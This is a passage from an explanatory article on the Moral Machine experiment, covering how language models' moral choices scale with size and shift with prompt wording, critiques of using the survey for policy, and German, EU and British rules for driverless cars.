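Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, gave 10,000 dilemmas to 75 model configurations, ranging from 0.27 billion to 1,000 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). Models with extended reasoning, which write out intermediate steps before answering, got only 5,000 because they were slower. For proprietary models, he had to rely on published size estimates.

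Larger models gave answers closer to people's. The distance was proportional to model size raised to the power −0.10, so it was about 21% smaller for a model ten times larger (10^−0.10 ≈ 0.79). On a logarithmic scale, size accounted for half of the variation in distance across models. Once Takemoto controlled for size, newer models were no closer than older ones. Reasoning also reduced the distance, mostly in small models. The following figures come from the coefficients in his supplement.

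| Parameters | Typical distance | Effect of reasoning on the distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1.39 | 30% lower |
| 10 billion | 1.11 | 20% lower |
| 100 billion | 0.89 | 9% lower |
| 1,000 billion | 0.71 | about 4% higher |

The last figure is too small to distinguish from no effect. Takemoto suggests that very large models already have most of what reasoning provides. He describes the overall trend as moral judgment emerging with scale.

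A model that picks at random scores between 1.1 and 1.2, which on this trend is also the typical score at around 7 billion parameters. Smaller models typically do worse than chance. The improvement up to about that size may therefore reflect a better ability to read two long options and answer the question, without any change in values. Reasoning could help small models in the same way.

About 95% of these models came out in 2024 or 2025, so the trend may not hold for the much more capable models released in 2026.

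### The same dilemmas in 107 languages

All of these tests compared models with a single worldwide average. Jin and colleagues asked whether a model's choices depend on the language of the question. They wrote 460 short dilemmas in English, translated them into 107 languages with Google Translate, and presented each one in both orders, for a total of 98,440 prompts. They then compared the choices of 19 models with the preferences of people in the countries where each language is spoken.

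The researchers kept only the six factors that describe the characters, such as age and species, and left out signals, passengers and swerving. The models tended to react to the word "swerving", so they replaced the two courses of action with a list of the two groups.

Very few models matched human preferences overall, and agreement varied considerably from one language to another. The researchers had been concerned that models would match people less closely in languages with little training text, but agreement was fairly similar in major and minor languages.

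### Changing the labels and the order

All the figures so far rest on the assumption that a model responds to the people in the dilemma and not to the layout of the question. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, tested this assumption by repeating Takemoto's first experiment with trivial changes, such as labelling the options "(A)" and "(B)" instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2".

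That change alone reversed 53% of the answers from a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and 20% of those from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Swapping the order of the options reversed 78% of the answers from Mistral 7B, another small model, and 19% of the large Llama's. Across 16 versions of the prompt, the large Llama chose the same group every time in only 12.6% of dilemmas, and the small Llama 2 did so in none.

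The researchers also found that Takemoto's program had not spread the groups in the dilemmas evenly between the two options. Choosing Case 1 saved the larger group about 75% of the time, and the pets equally often. A model that always answered "Case 1" would therefore have seemed to favour larger groups (an AMCE of about 0.5) and pets over humans (about −0.5).

The problem was worse in the comparison between passengers and pedestrians, because one option always saved the passengers and the other always saved the pedestrians. A model that favored one option's label would therefore appear to favor one of the two groups. When Oh and Demberg gave GPT-4 a balanced set of dilemmas, it chose the second option in 64% of its valid answers. In the original set, a bias of that size could by itself produce an AMCE of nearly 0.3 for passengers versus pedestrians.

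The comparison of 52 models built its dilemmas by the earlier method. If those dilemmas have the same imbalance, its figures for passengers and pedestrians are suspect. For example, Gemini 1.5 Flash's AMCE changed from −0.7, strongly favouring passengers, to +0.7, strongly favouring pedestrians, between two versions. Google may have changed the model's priorities that much, but the newer version may also just choose the other label more often.

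Oh and Demberg conclude that earlier findings about the morals of language models "cannot be upheld", which is fair for the small models but too sweeping for the large ones. In a further test, they used dilemmas that differed in only one factor and compared a model's answer to the original prompt with its answers to two altered versions. A model failed a dilemma if the three answers didn't all match, which would happen 75% of the time if it guessed. On average, the large Llama failed in 16% of dilemmas about species, 22% about numbers, 45% about status, 59% about age and fitness, and 70% about gender. Its preferences for humans and for larger groups therefore mostly hold when the prompt is reworded, but its answers about gender are close to guesses.

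People are not perfectly consistent either. In the kidney studies, participants changed their answers to the same choice 6% to 20% of the time. The large Llama changed a similar share of its answers, 11% to 14%, when the researchers kept the "Case" labels and altered only the punctuation or phrasing. But order and labels affected even the large Llama's answers a good deal, whereas moving a picture from left to right in the Moral Machine had little effect on people's choices.

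The large Llama model could follow the instructions. In a control test where one option killed everybody and the other killed nobody, it chose correctly 99% of the time with the "Case" labels. Oh and Demberg interpret its inconsistency in the real dilemmas as a failure of moral reasoning. The inconsistency could equally come from indifference, since a model that has no preference between a man and a woman but must choose one has only the layout to base its choice on.

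One remedy for order bias is to ask every question in both orders and average the answers. Goel and colleagues had to do this even for their small network trained on the Moral Machine data, because its predictions changed when the two groups swapped places. Averaging removes this bias from the AMCEs, but it also hides how often a model's answer changes with the order.

### Refusals and forced answers

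Some models declined to choose. In Takemoto's first study, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave valid answers to about 95% of the dilemmas, and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 to about 80%. The 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 gave almost none, so Takemoto left it out. Oh and Demberg also left it out, although they think a model should ideally decline when it can't reason reliably about a case.

Discarding refusals can also create apparent preferences. Suppose a model refuses to choose in 80 of 100 dilemmas between men and women because it has no preference, and spares the women in 14 of the remaining 20. With the refusals discarded, its AMCE for gender is 0.4, four times the human figure. Counting each refusal as an even split would give 0.08. Discarding refusals can't explain much about GPT-4's results, because it refused so rarely, but it matters more for models that refuse more often.

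Forcing a model to answer can change its answer. Jin and colleagues wrote the beginning of the model's reply, up to the words "it should save", and let the model complete the sentence. This nearly always produces a choice, but not necessarily one the model would have made if it were free to object. Oh and Demberg tried to stop refusals by telling models never to start a reply with "I". With the original labels, that instruction reversed 87% of the small Llama 2's valid answers.

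None of these tests gave models the option to answer that the lives count equally. When people were given that option, the result on gender changed from a large majority for saving women to near-unanimous support for equal treatment. Until a test offers models the same option, a positive AMCE for gender can't show that a model would recommend that cars take gender into account.

### Training a model towards a moral theory

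Developers can also try to give a model particular preferences and see whether they carry over to driverless cars. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of GPT-4o, each on 400 worked examples from economic games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma. In that game, two players do best together by cooperating, but each can gain by cheating. The "rational" version learned to maximise its own payoff. The "moral" version also learned to consider what would happen if everybody acted the same way.

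The researchers call their test the Moral Machine, but they used two earlier surveys by Bonnefon and colleagues about cars that sacrifice their passengers. The models often refused to answer until the researchers told them that the scenarios were hypothetical. Both trained versions and the original GPT-4o then answered every time that sacrificing one passenger for ten pedestrians was the moral choice, compared with 74% to 79% of people. Training did affect the models' answers about which car they would buy.

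| Stated likelihood of buying, out of 100 | People | Original GPT-4o | Rational version | Moral version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car that saves the most lives, riding with family | 27 | 66 | 20 | 66 |
| Car that saves the most lives, riding with a coworker | 37 | 71 | 88 | 67 |
| Car that protects its passengers, riding with family | 46 | 14 | 0 | 7 |
| Car that protects its passengers, riding with a coworker | 41 | 21 | 1 | 2 |

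The moral version treated family and coworkers alike, as its training would suggest. Lu and colleagues attribute the rational version's sharp drop when family is in the car to self-interest, but this is hard to reconcile with its complete lack of interest in a car that would protect them. Its average of 20 is also misleading, because the answers are spread exactly as they would be if a fifth were 100 and the rest 0. The training clearly changed the model's answers in an unfamiliar setting, but they don't look much like the answers of a person who wants to survive.

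### Why a model might agree with people

A low distance between a model's answers and the public's could mean that the model learned general values from text, that it is repeating the published results, or that it picked up common phrases and associations that happen to favor the same choices.

Matching people's choices doesn't require much understanding. Goel and colleagues' small network predicts most individual answers because it learned from millions of others, without any training on text. A language model didn't get that training on answers, so its agreement with people needs another explanation.

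Takemoto thinks memorisation is unlikely. Developers rarely disclose their training data, so he could not check whether it included the dilemmas, but the program can generate so many combinations that the data probably didn't include the same ones. This rules out memorised answers to particular dilemmas, but a model trained on any of the many summaries of the *Nature* paper could still apply the headline findings to new cases.

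The models' errors are better evidence that they weren't just repeating the published results. The *Nature* paper presents sparing the young as one of the three strongest preferences, but GPT-4o had an AMCE of only 0.2 for age, and later versions of GPT-3.5 had one near zero. Many models also reversed the published preference for sparing the fit. A model repeating the results should have got both preferences right.

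bin Ahmad and Takemoto suggest that models absorb protective principles from text, such as "women and children first", and then exaggerate them. That would fit the strong preference for women in several models and the preference for large or low-status people in some. But it should also have produced a strong preference for children. Developers' safety training could account for some of the same results, since a model trained to avoid prejudice might well hesitate to favour athletes and executives.

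Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by asking a model both what the car should do in each dilemma and how the public's answers were split. A model that correctly predicts the public's answer but chooses differently has learned the survey results but isn't copying them. If its choices also stay the same when researchers change the characters, reword the questions and add an option to treat the lives equally, the case that it has learned values would be much stronger.

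## Proposals to use the data in vehicle policy, and the rules adopted

The Moral Machine team wanted governments to pay attention to the public's answers, but asked for less than many critics assume. Germany has since passed a law that gives human life priority, as the public wanted, but forbids cars to favour the young.

### What the team asked of policymakers

Awad and colleagues call the preferences for sparing humans, more lives and the young "building blocks" for discussing machine ethics, but say policymakers may reject them. They do not think public opinion should necessarily be "the primary arbiter of ethical policy".

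Their main example is children. They argue that a government that gives children no special status has to explain why and prepare for a strong backlash when a car sacrifices children. They call this backlash inevitable, but answers to an online quiz can't establish how people would react to a real death, and most people in Bigman and Gray's survey wanted cars to ignore age when given that option. The public might be just as angry about a car that deliberately swerved into a pensioner. The duty to explain is more convincing, because a government that overrides a common view should give its reasons whether or not anyone protests.

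In their reply to Bigman and Gray, Awad and colleagues describe the aim more modestly, as anticipating how the public will feel about the decisions people program into cars. They also point out that anyone setting the rules before the cars go on sale has to rely on stated preferences, since there are no purchases to study yet.

In 2020, members of the team described how experts and the public could share the work. Engineers would explain what the machines can do. Philosophers, lawyers and social theorists would propose how the machines ought to behave and look for hidden moral hazards. Behavioural scientists would measure what the public expects, and regulators would monitor the cars on the road and adjust companies' incentives. The team called this "society in the loop" and expected the process to be slow and to take many rounds.

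Under this plan, policy experts make the decisions without a referendum. If they reject the public's view, they at least know where to expect resistance. If they can't agree among themselves, they may use public opinion as a tie-breaker. This gives the public more power than it first seems to, because experts disagree mostly about the hard questions, such as whether to sacrifice one person to save two, and the survey would decide those. Any flaw in the survey would then matter as much as it would in a vote.

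The team also considered whether it was too early to make rules. Early rules rest on poor forecasts of what a technology will do, but if regulators wait, the technology will already have spread. The team argued that it may be too early to regulate but not too early to ask the public, because asking can take years. To address the worry that gruesome dilemmas might put people off driverless cars, the team compared people who had and hadn't come across such dilemmas before, and ran an experiment on first exposure. It found no statistical evidence of harm in either.

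The same rule may also meet more resistance in some countries than in others. In 2018 the consultancy KPMG ranked the Netherlands, Singapore, the United States, Sweden and Britain as the countries most ready for driverless cars. Based on the Moral Machine answers, the team expected a rule that disadvantages jaywalkers to be popular in the first two and to cause anger in the other three.

### Screening preferences before using them

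In its proposal, the team doesn't say how policymakers should decide which preferences to follow. Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021) offer a procedure in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*. They argue that policymakers shouldn't adopt a preference just because it is strong. Smaller trolley studies have found that many people favour compatriots over foreigners, and that some discriminate by race. If the Moral Machine had included ethnicity, its results might well have shown a strong preference for people's own group, and governments would have had to ignore it.

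They also reject leaving the matter to ethical theory. The main theories give conflicting answers to trolley dilemmas, and policymakers could pick whichever one suits them. The theories also rest partly on the intuitions of a small number of philosophers, so relying on theory alone would risk replacing the tyranny of the majority with "the tyranny of the unusual few".

One of their arguments against following the strongest preferences seems to rest on a misreading. They write that people in Eastern countries care more about sparing the lawful than about sparing the young. The chart in *Nature* that compares the three groups of countries uses rescaled scores, which don't show which of a group's own preferences is stronger. In the AMCEs for individual countries, the weakest preference for sparing the young in any country is about as strong as the strongest preference for sparing the lawful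 in any country, so people in Eastern countries almost certainly care more about sparing the young too.

The procedure adapts reflective equilibrium, a method associated with Rawls in which a person adjusts their judgments about particular cases and their general principles until the two fit together. In the collective version, the judgments come from the public and the principles from several competing theories. The aim is only to find a policy that the public can support and that is consistent with most of the theories, so nobody has to settle which theory is true.

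Policymakers would begin by screening the data, which Savulescu and colleagues also call "laundering". They would discard answers that depend on wording, order or a passing mood, and check that participants understood the question, had time to think and represented the population. Where possible, they would also compare what people say with what they do. Savulescu and colleagues give the example of Down syndrome. In surveys, fewer than 45% of pregnant women say they would end a pregnancy after a diagnosis, but over 90% of those who receive one do so. (Some of this gap may exist because women who choose to be tested differ from those who don't.)

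Policymakers would then compare the remaining preferences with the ethical theories that philosophers take seriously. They would drop any preference that most theories reject, even if it is popular, and would have strong reason to base policy on one that most theories support. Savulescu and colleagues offer no set formula for preferences on which the theories split, but they suggest giving more weight to theories that better reflect the public's views. Citizens' juries would debate the issues first, and a smaller group of policymakers and experts would make the final recommendation.

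Savulescu and colleagues screen the Moral Machine data too leniently. They are reassured that the sample was large and that men and women, rich and poor, and other groups all had preferences in the same direction. But a large sample doesn't correct for who chose to visit the site. They also say that respondents answered the same way whether they read descriptions or used the pictures, but the Moral Machine team had found somewhat stronger preferences among people who opened the descriptions, and both versions forced a choice.

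They don't discuss the effect of allowing people to choose equality, although Bigman and Gray had published it the year before. If an answer has to stay the same when the question is presented differently, the preference for women should fail at this stage, because nearly everyone gave it up when they could choose equality. The preference for the young would be doubtful. The preference for saving more lives would pass, since more than four in five people kept it under the blunter wording.

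### More lives, the young and women

Savulescu and colleagues apply their procedure to three of the Moral Machine's preferences, using three ethical theories. Utilitarianism favours whatever produces the most well-being. Contractualism, in the simplified form they use, favours the rule people would choose from behind the veil of ignorance. The Kantian approach holds that everyone has equal dignity, so nobody may trade away some people's rights for the good of others.

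| Preference | Utilitarian | Contractualist | Kantian | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More lives over fewer | For | For | Against | Strong claim to shape policy |
| Young over old | For | Probably for | Against | Possibly relevant when the age gap is large |
| Women over men | No reason for it | Against | Against | Reject |

A strict Kantian might follow the philosopher John Taurek on whether to save the greater number. If a rescuer could reach only one of two lifeboats, one carrying one person and the other five, Taurek would toss a coin to give all six an equal chance. Savulescu and colleagues reply that hardly anyone accepts this. In an earlier study of scarce intensive-care places, which one of them worked on, only two of 109 participants tossed a coin between saving one life and saving five. Support for a coin toss seems to grow when the numbers are closer, as in the experiment by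 Bodenschatz and colleagues with one death against two.

Utilitarians count the years of well-being ahead, which usually favors younger people, and a person behind the veil of ignorance would probably rather save the version of themselves who has lived less. In the intensive care study, however, participants choosing between two infants saved the one who would live much longer, but mostly preferred a coin toss when the difference in life expectancy was as small as 40 years versus 41. Savulescu and colleagues therefore suggest that a car might save a 10-year-old over an 80-year-old but choose at random between a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old.

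Extending the result from infants to pensioners is a large step, because two infants have lived equally long and the study can't show how much it matters to people that an 80-year-old has already had a long life. The car would also have to guess ages well enough to determine which side of the cutoff a case fell on.

The utilitarian sees no reliable link between a person's sex and their future well-being, and someone who might turn out to be either a man or a woman would want an equal chance for each. But women live a few years longer on average, so a utilitarian who counted every year would have a slight reason to favour them. The two approaches therefore agree on treating men and women equally only if the procedure ignores small differences, as the participants in the intensive care study did.

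In the table, age has the same support as the number of lives, with the public and two theories in favour and one theory against. Yet Savulescu and colleagues firmly accept using the number of lives and hesitate over age. Their hesitation is reasonable, but it comes from their own judgment of how much each objection matters rather than from the procedure. They acknowledge that this kind of work is rarely mechanical. A different panel could follow the same steps, give the Kantian objection more weight and ban the use of age. The procedure is better at excluding preferences that no theory supports, such as those for women or for one's own ethnic group, than at deciding between preferences that some theories support.

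### Objections to the way this survey asked

Several critics object more to what the Moral Machine encouraged people to think about than to consulting the public. Jaques, in *Why the moral machine is a monster*, argues that the design invites bias. If respondents know only that one possible victim is a doctor and the other is homeless, they will use that difference because they have little else to go on. Presenting it as grounds for a choice also implies that it matters. Yet respondents can learn very little about a person from these labels. Jaques notes that many homeless people are veterans and that one well-known doctor molested hundreds of young gymnasts.

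The team said that it did not endorse valuing some people above others, and it included these features to find out whether people would use them. The slider results are a better reply. Users most often chose equality for status, which supports Jaques's explanation of the status result but also shows that researchers can detect this sort of bias in a survey by asking the question in more than one way.

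Jaques considers it a more basic problem that "an algorithm isn't a person, it's a policy". A driver who swerves away from a baby and hits an old man does so once, but a program would do it everywhere. She imagines a supermarket car park where children run about safely while cars veer into the elderly to avoid them, until old people can no longer go shopping. Similarly, if cars always left the road to avoid pedestrians, the pavement would become the dangerous place to walk. A rule that disfavoured jaywalkers would amount to a death penalty for a minor offence.

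The car park example is exaggerated, because cars there move slowly enough to stop, and a rule about victims would apply only when a car couldn't avoid hitting someone. If such cases are as rare as many engineers believe, the rule would hardly affect where old people could go. But Jaques is right that a rule can be unfair even if it seldom applies, because it puts the same people at a disadvantage on every street. She is also right that the site asked what one car should do in one crash. Surveys can avoid this problem by asking about general policy, as Bigman and Gray did.

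Policy can also include options that no picture of a crash shows. Jaques suggests guardrails, better-placed crossings and clear sightlines, so that fewer cars end up unable to stop. For the remaining cases, she leans towards leaving the outcome partly to chance, because it seems unfair to decide in advance who will benefit or suffer from bad luck. Researchers could survey people about these options too, but the answers would be about road design rather than whom to spare.

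An essay in The Conversation, published on the day the results came out, makes two further objections. The quiz records people's first judgments, but a car can't panic, so it should apply their best ones. The survey also doesn't measure how much more people care about one victim than another, and a car's software needs that information whenever outcomes are uncertain. Suppose a car must choose between a 10% risk of killing a child and a 50% risk of killing a pensioner. If it minimises weighted harm, it should protect the child only if the child counts for more than five times as much (0.5 ÷ 0.1 = 5). We can't tell from the AMCE of 0.49 for age whether the public would give the child that much weight. A survey that varied the odds and gave people time to think could address both objections, though it would probably reach far fewer people.

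Dewitt, Fischhoff and Sahlin (2019), in *'Moral machine' experiment is no basis for policymaking*, a one-page letter to *Nature*, opposed relying on the results for policy. Awad and colleagues had already warned policymakers not to treat the data as "the final word on societal preferences", because the sample might not represent each country. The two sides may therefore differ less than the letter's title suggests, since both reject letting the results decide policy. If the letter means that the results should have no influence at all, Awad's team can reply that officials will form some idea of public opinion anyway, and that a flawed survey may be better than a guess. However, tiny margins of error can make an unrepresentative survey look more authoritative than an acknowledged guess.

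### Objections that apply to any survey

The philosopher John Harris has objections that a more representative sample and better questions wouldn't answer. In *The Immoral Machine* (2019), he reconstructs the team's argument in four steps and thinks it fails at every one. First, researchers find out what the public prefers. Second, they use this to claim popular acceptance and to persuade buyers that the cars have the best solutions. Third, they take the public's agreement as a moral licence. Fourth, they conclude that manufacturers may program cars to kill people outside the vehicle to save the vehicle and its occupants.

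Part of this criticism does not apply to Awad and colleagues. They allow policymakers to reject even the strongest public preferences, so they do not treat agreement as enough to justify a policy. Their respondents also slightly preferred to spare pedestrians over passengers. The third step more fairly describes the voting system that some team members helped to build, which would use the public's averaged answers to decide cases that the law leaves open.

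Harris also accuses the team of ignoring the law. He cites an English case from 1884 in which shipwrecked sailors killed and ate a cabin boy to survive. The court rejected their defence of necessity and convicted them of murder. Harris infers that nobody may give a car advance permission to kill innocent people either. He also cites the case of conjoined twins in Manchester, whom doctors separated in 2000 knowing that the weaker twin would die. The doctors operated only after a long legal process, and Harris calls it naive to think a survey could settle such questions in advance.

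Paulo and colleagues give the fullest reply, arguing that a democracy can change its laws within the limits of its constitution and that public opinion is a legitimate reason to do so. A preference is therefore not immoral just because it conflicts with current law. They add that the Manchester ruling itself weakened the English rule against necessity, and that other legal systems treat such cases differently. German lawyers discuss an ancient example in which two shipwrecked sailors reach for a plank that can carry only one. The sailor who pushes the other off breaks the law but goes unpunished, because the law can't demand that people sacrifice themselves.

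This excuse doesn't help a car manufacturer much, because on the prevailing view in Germany it covers only people whose own lives are at stake, and a programmer in an office is in no danger. Paulo and colleagues therefore argue that driverless cars need new law. Earlier cases dealt with people who acted in an emergency, whereas a legislature can decide about crashes years before they happen. If the legislature forbids any choice between victims, a car might kill two groups when it could have saved one. They suggest that the state's duty to protect life might even oblige the state to allow the choice.

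That argument is strong when everyone will otherwise die, but weaker for the Moral Machine's own dilemmas, in which one group always survives if the car stays on course. In those dilemmas, the law would have to permit a car to turn towards people who were safe, which is much closer to what Harris objects to.

Harris's other main complaint is that preferences are not morality. He argues that public morality developed slowly and often painfully through history, art, literature and personal experience. He compares asking visitors to a website what is right to finding out whether the world is flat by asking people which answer they would prefer. Bonnefon has replied that the team never meant to use a poll to decide what is right. He thinks it is fine to trust well-informed specialists, but unfortunate that citizens had no chance to give their views, especially where the specialists disagreed.

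Paulo and colleagues add that the specialists' intuitions may be no better. Studies have found that the order and wording of a dilemma also influence professional philosophers. This evidence concerns quick judgments about cases, so philosophers may still be better at finding flaws in an argument. Paulo and colleagues also see a limit to what majorities can settle. If 70% of a population is elderly and votes to save the elderly, the result may reflect only self-interest.

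The essay in The Conversation raises the related objection that a survey records what people choose but not why, a problem that better sampling would not fix. A driver who had killed someone couldn't justify it by saying that most people would have done the same. Democratic citizens owe each other reasons, so they need to debate the rules as well as vote on them. The citizens' juries that Savulescu and colleagues propose would partly meet this need, with the survey as a starting point for debate.

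LaCroix, in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, argues that researchers have misunderstood what dilemmas are for. In machine learning, a benchmark is a set of test cases with a way of scoring the answers. An image classifier's score of 85% is meaningful because each picture has a correct label, but a moral dilemma is designed to have no correct answer. Philosophers change one detail of a dilemma at a time, see where people's intuitions change, and try to explain why. Foot's tram case, for example, was part of an argument about abortion. Scoring a program against the public's answers therefore measures how well it matches public opinion, and calling that score "ethical performance" confuses public opinion with ethics. LaCroix worries that companies could use such a score to sell a car as ethical.

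People who doubt that moral facts exist might argue that public acceptance is the closest thing to a right answer. LaCroix grants this but says it is irrelevant, because many researchers believe they are measuring ethics when they are measuring opinion. A better reply is that some Moral Machine scenarios aren't real dilemmas, such as the choice between killing a man or a cat, or between killing a group or the same group plus one more person. A program that regularly chose the worse outcome in these cases, with nothing else at stake, would have a serious fault. The scenarios could therefore help catch gross errors, even though they can't rank good programs by how ethical they are.

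Hubert Etienne, whose 2020 criticism LaCroix summarises, objects to basing machine ethics on voting because both the survey and the voting system aim at what society will accept rather than what is fair or right, and because people's opinions about dilemmas may change a great deal over time. Génova, Moreno and González (2023) similarly object in *Machine Ethics* that the approach reduces ethics to imitating the majority. They argue that ethical reasoning includes asking which goals are worth pursuing, which a machine that copies people's choices never does.

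The best defence is that public acceptance matters morally in its own right, since an unpopular rule could lead to deaths by keeping people in ordinary cars. That is a good reason to check whether the public would accept a rule, but it doesn't make a popular rule fair. Changing opinions are a smaller problem, since a government can repeat the survey and revise its rules. Etienne's objection is strongest against the voting system, where the averaged votes directly determine the decision.

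### Germany's ethics rules and its law

Germany's transport minister appointed an ethics commission on automated driving in 2016, which published a code of twenty rules in June 2017. The *Nature* paper came out sixteen months later, so its results can't have influenced the code. The code was the only official guidance on such choices at the time, and Awad and colleagues used it to see where the public and the experts differed.

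The German ethics commission's rules agree with the Moral Machine preferences on animals but not on age. Rule 7 gives human life priority, so a car must accept harm to animals or property if this prevents injury to people. Rule 9 strictly prohibits any distinction by personal features such as age, gender, or physical or mental constitution. It therefore also excludes the weaker preferences for sparing women and fit people, and would exclude the exceptions that Savulescu and colleagues consider for very severe disabilities.

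Rule 9 is less clear about whether cars may be programmed to save the greater number of people. It forbids offsetting victims against one another, but adds that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. These statements are easier to reconcile if the second is about rules that people adopt in advance, when nobody knows which group they will be in. In a crash, however, applying such a rule still means sacrificing a particular person to save others. Awad and colleagues conclude that the code permits programming cars to save more people, and that a manufacturer that did so would have strong public support.

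The rule also forbids those who create traffic risks from sacrificing people who are not involved. Savulescu and colleagues take this to mean that a car may not change course to hit a bystander, which fits the public's weak preference for staying on course. Awad and colleagues doubt that it would suit every country, because respondents in countries with weaker institutions were more tolerant of jaywalkers. That correlation was modest and concerned only jaywalkers, so it is weak evidence of how people would treat a bystander who had done nothing wrong.

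Parts of the code became law in 2021, when Germany amended its road traffic act to allow driverless vehicles in regular service. Under section 1e, as summarised by the Library of Congress (2021), a vehicle must have an accident avoidance system designed to avoid and reduce damage. If an accident is unavoidable, the system must give the highest priority to protecting human life. If harm to human life is also unavoidable, it may not give further weight to personal characteristics such as age, sex, and physical or mental constitution. The law therefore matches the public's preference for sparing humans over animals but forbids acting on its preferences for sparing the young, women and the fit. Social status isn't among the examples, but the ban seems to cover it too, because it is a personal characteristic.

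The law has no rule on whether a car should save more people when it can't save everyone. Section 1e omits the code's statement on numbers and its protection of uninvolved people, although a duty to reduce damage might seem to imply that the car should save more people. Kirchmair (2023), in *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, writes of the "(non-)regulation" of moral dilemmas in the act, and Paulo and colleagues call the position ambiguous. For example, if a car is heading for one woman and could swerve into one man, its makers may not use gender to decide, but the law gives them no other criterion.

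In its bill for the act, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes*, the government explained that it wanted to move driverless vehicles from testing into regular operation. Dilemmas were not the main purpose, but Kirchmair notes that the trolley problem influenced the commission whose report helped prepare the way for the act. That influence came from the philosophical debate, and the act doesn't mention the Moral Machine.

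A 2022 regulation, which Germany amended in May 2026, sets out the technical details. It requires the federal vehicle authority to examine, among other things, a manufacturer's plan for information security. In 2026 the research service of the Bundestag, Germany's parliament, still described the country as an international pioneer in legislation on automated driving.

### European and British rules

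In September 2020, an expert group chaired by Bonnefon, one of the Moral Machine's creators, advised the European Commission on the ethics of driverless vehicles. The group therefore knew how the public had answered, but it did not recommend the public's ranking of victims. It thought regulators might be unable to prescribe exactly what a car does in an unavoidable crash, and proposed judging the car by how it distributes risk over all its driving. If that distribution makes the roads safer and treats different kinds of road user fairly, the group would also accept the car's behaviour in a rare dilemma.

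The Moral Machine team illustrated the same issue that year with an invented example in which ordinary cars kill 80 passengers and 20 cyclists. One program would cut this to 15 passengers and 5 cyclists, and another to 1 passenger and 19 cyclists. Both reduce the deaths from 100 to 20, but the second saves only one cyclist. The website's answers can't settle which program is better, because its respondents never chose between two ways of distributing risk like these. The expert group's advice to protect vulnerable road users would count against the second.

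The group's advice was not binding, but in 2022 the European Union adopted a binding regulation on the approval of automated driving systems. Like the German law, it forbids a system to weigh people by their personal characteristics when some risk to human life is unavoidable. It also forbids giving the protection of people outside the vehicle lower priority than the protection of those inside. This rules out cars that always put their passengers first, which participants in the surveys by Bonnefon and colleagues had preferred to buy. The rule allows cars to follow the weak preference for sparing pedestrians, but doesn't require them to.

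Britain chose a more general standard. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to issue a statement of safety principles. These must aim to make automated vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make Britain's roads safer than they would be without such vehicles. The Act doesn't mention the Moral Machine, rank humans above animals or forbid choosing victims by age. The principles could address such choices, but a car with no rule for choosing victims could meet both aims if it crashed rarely enough.
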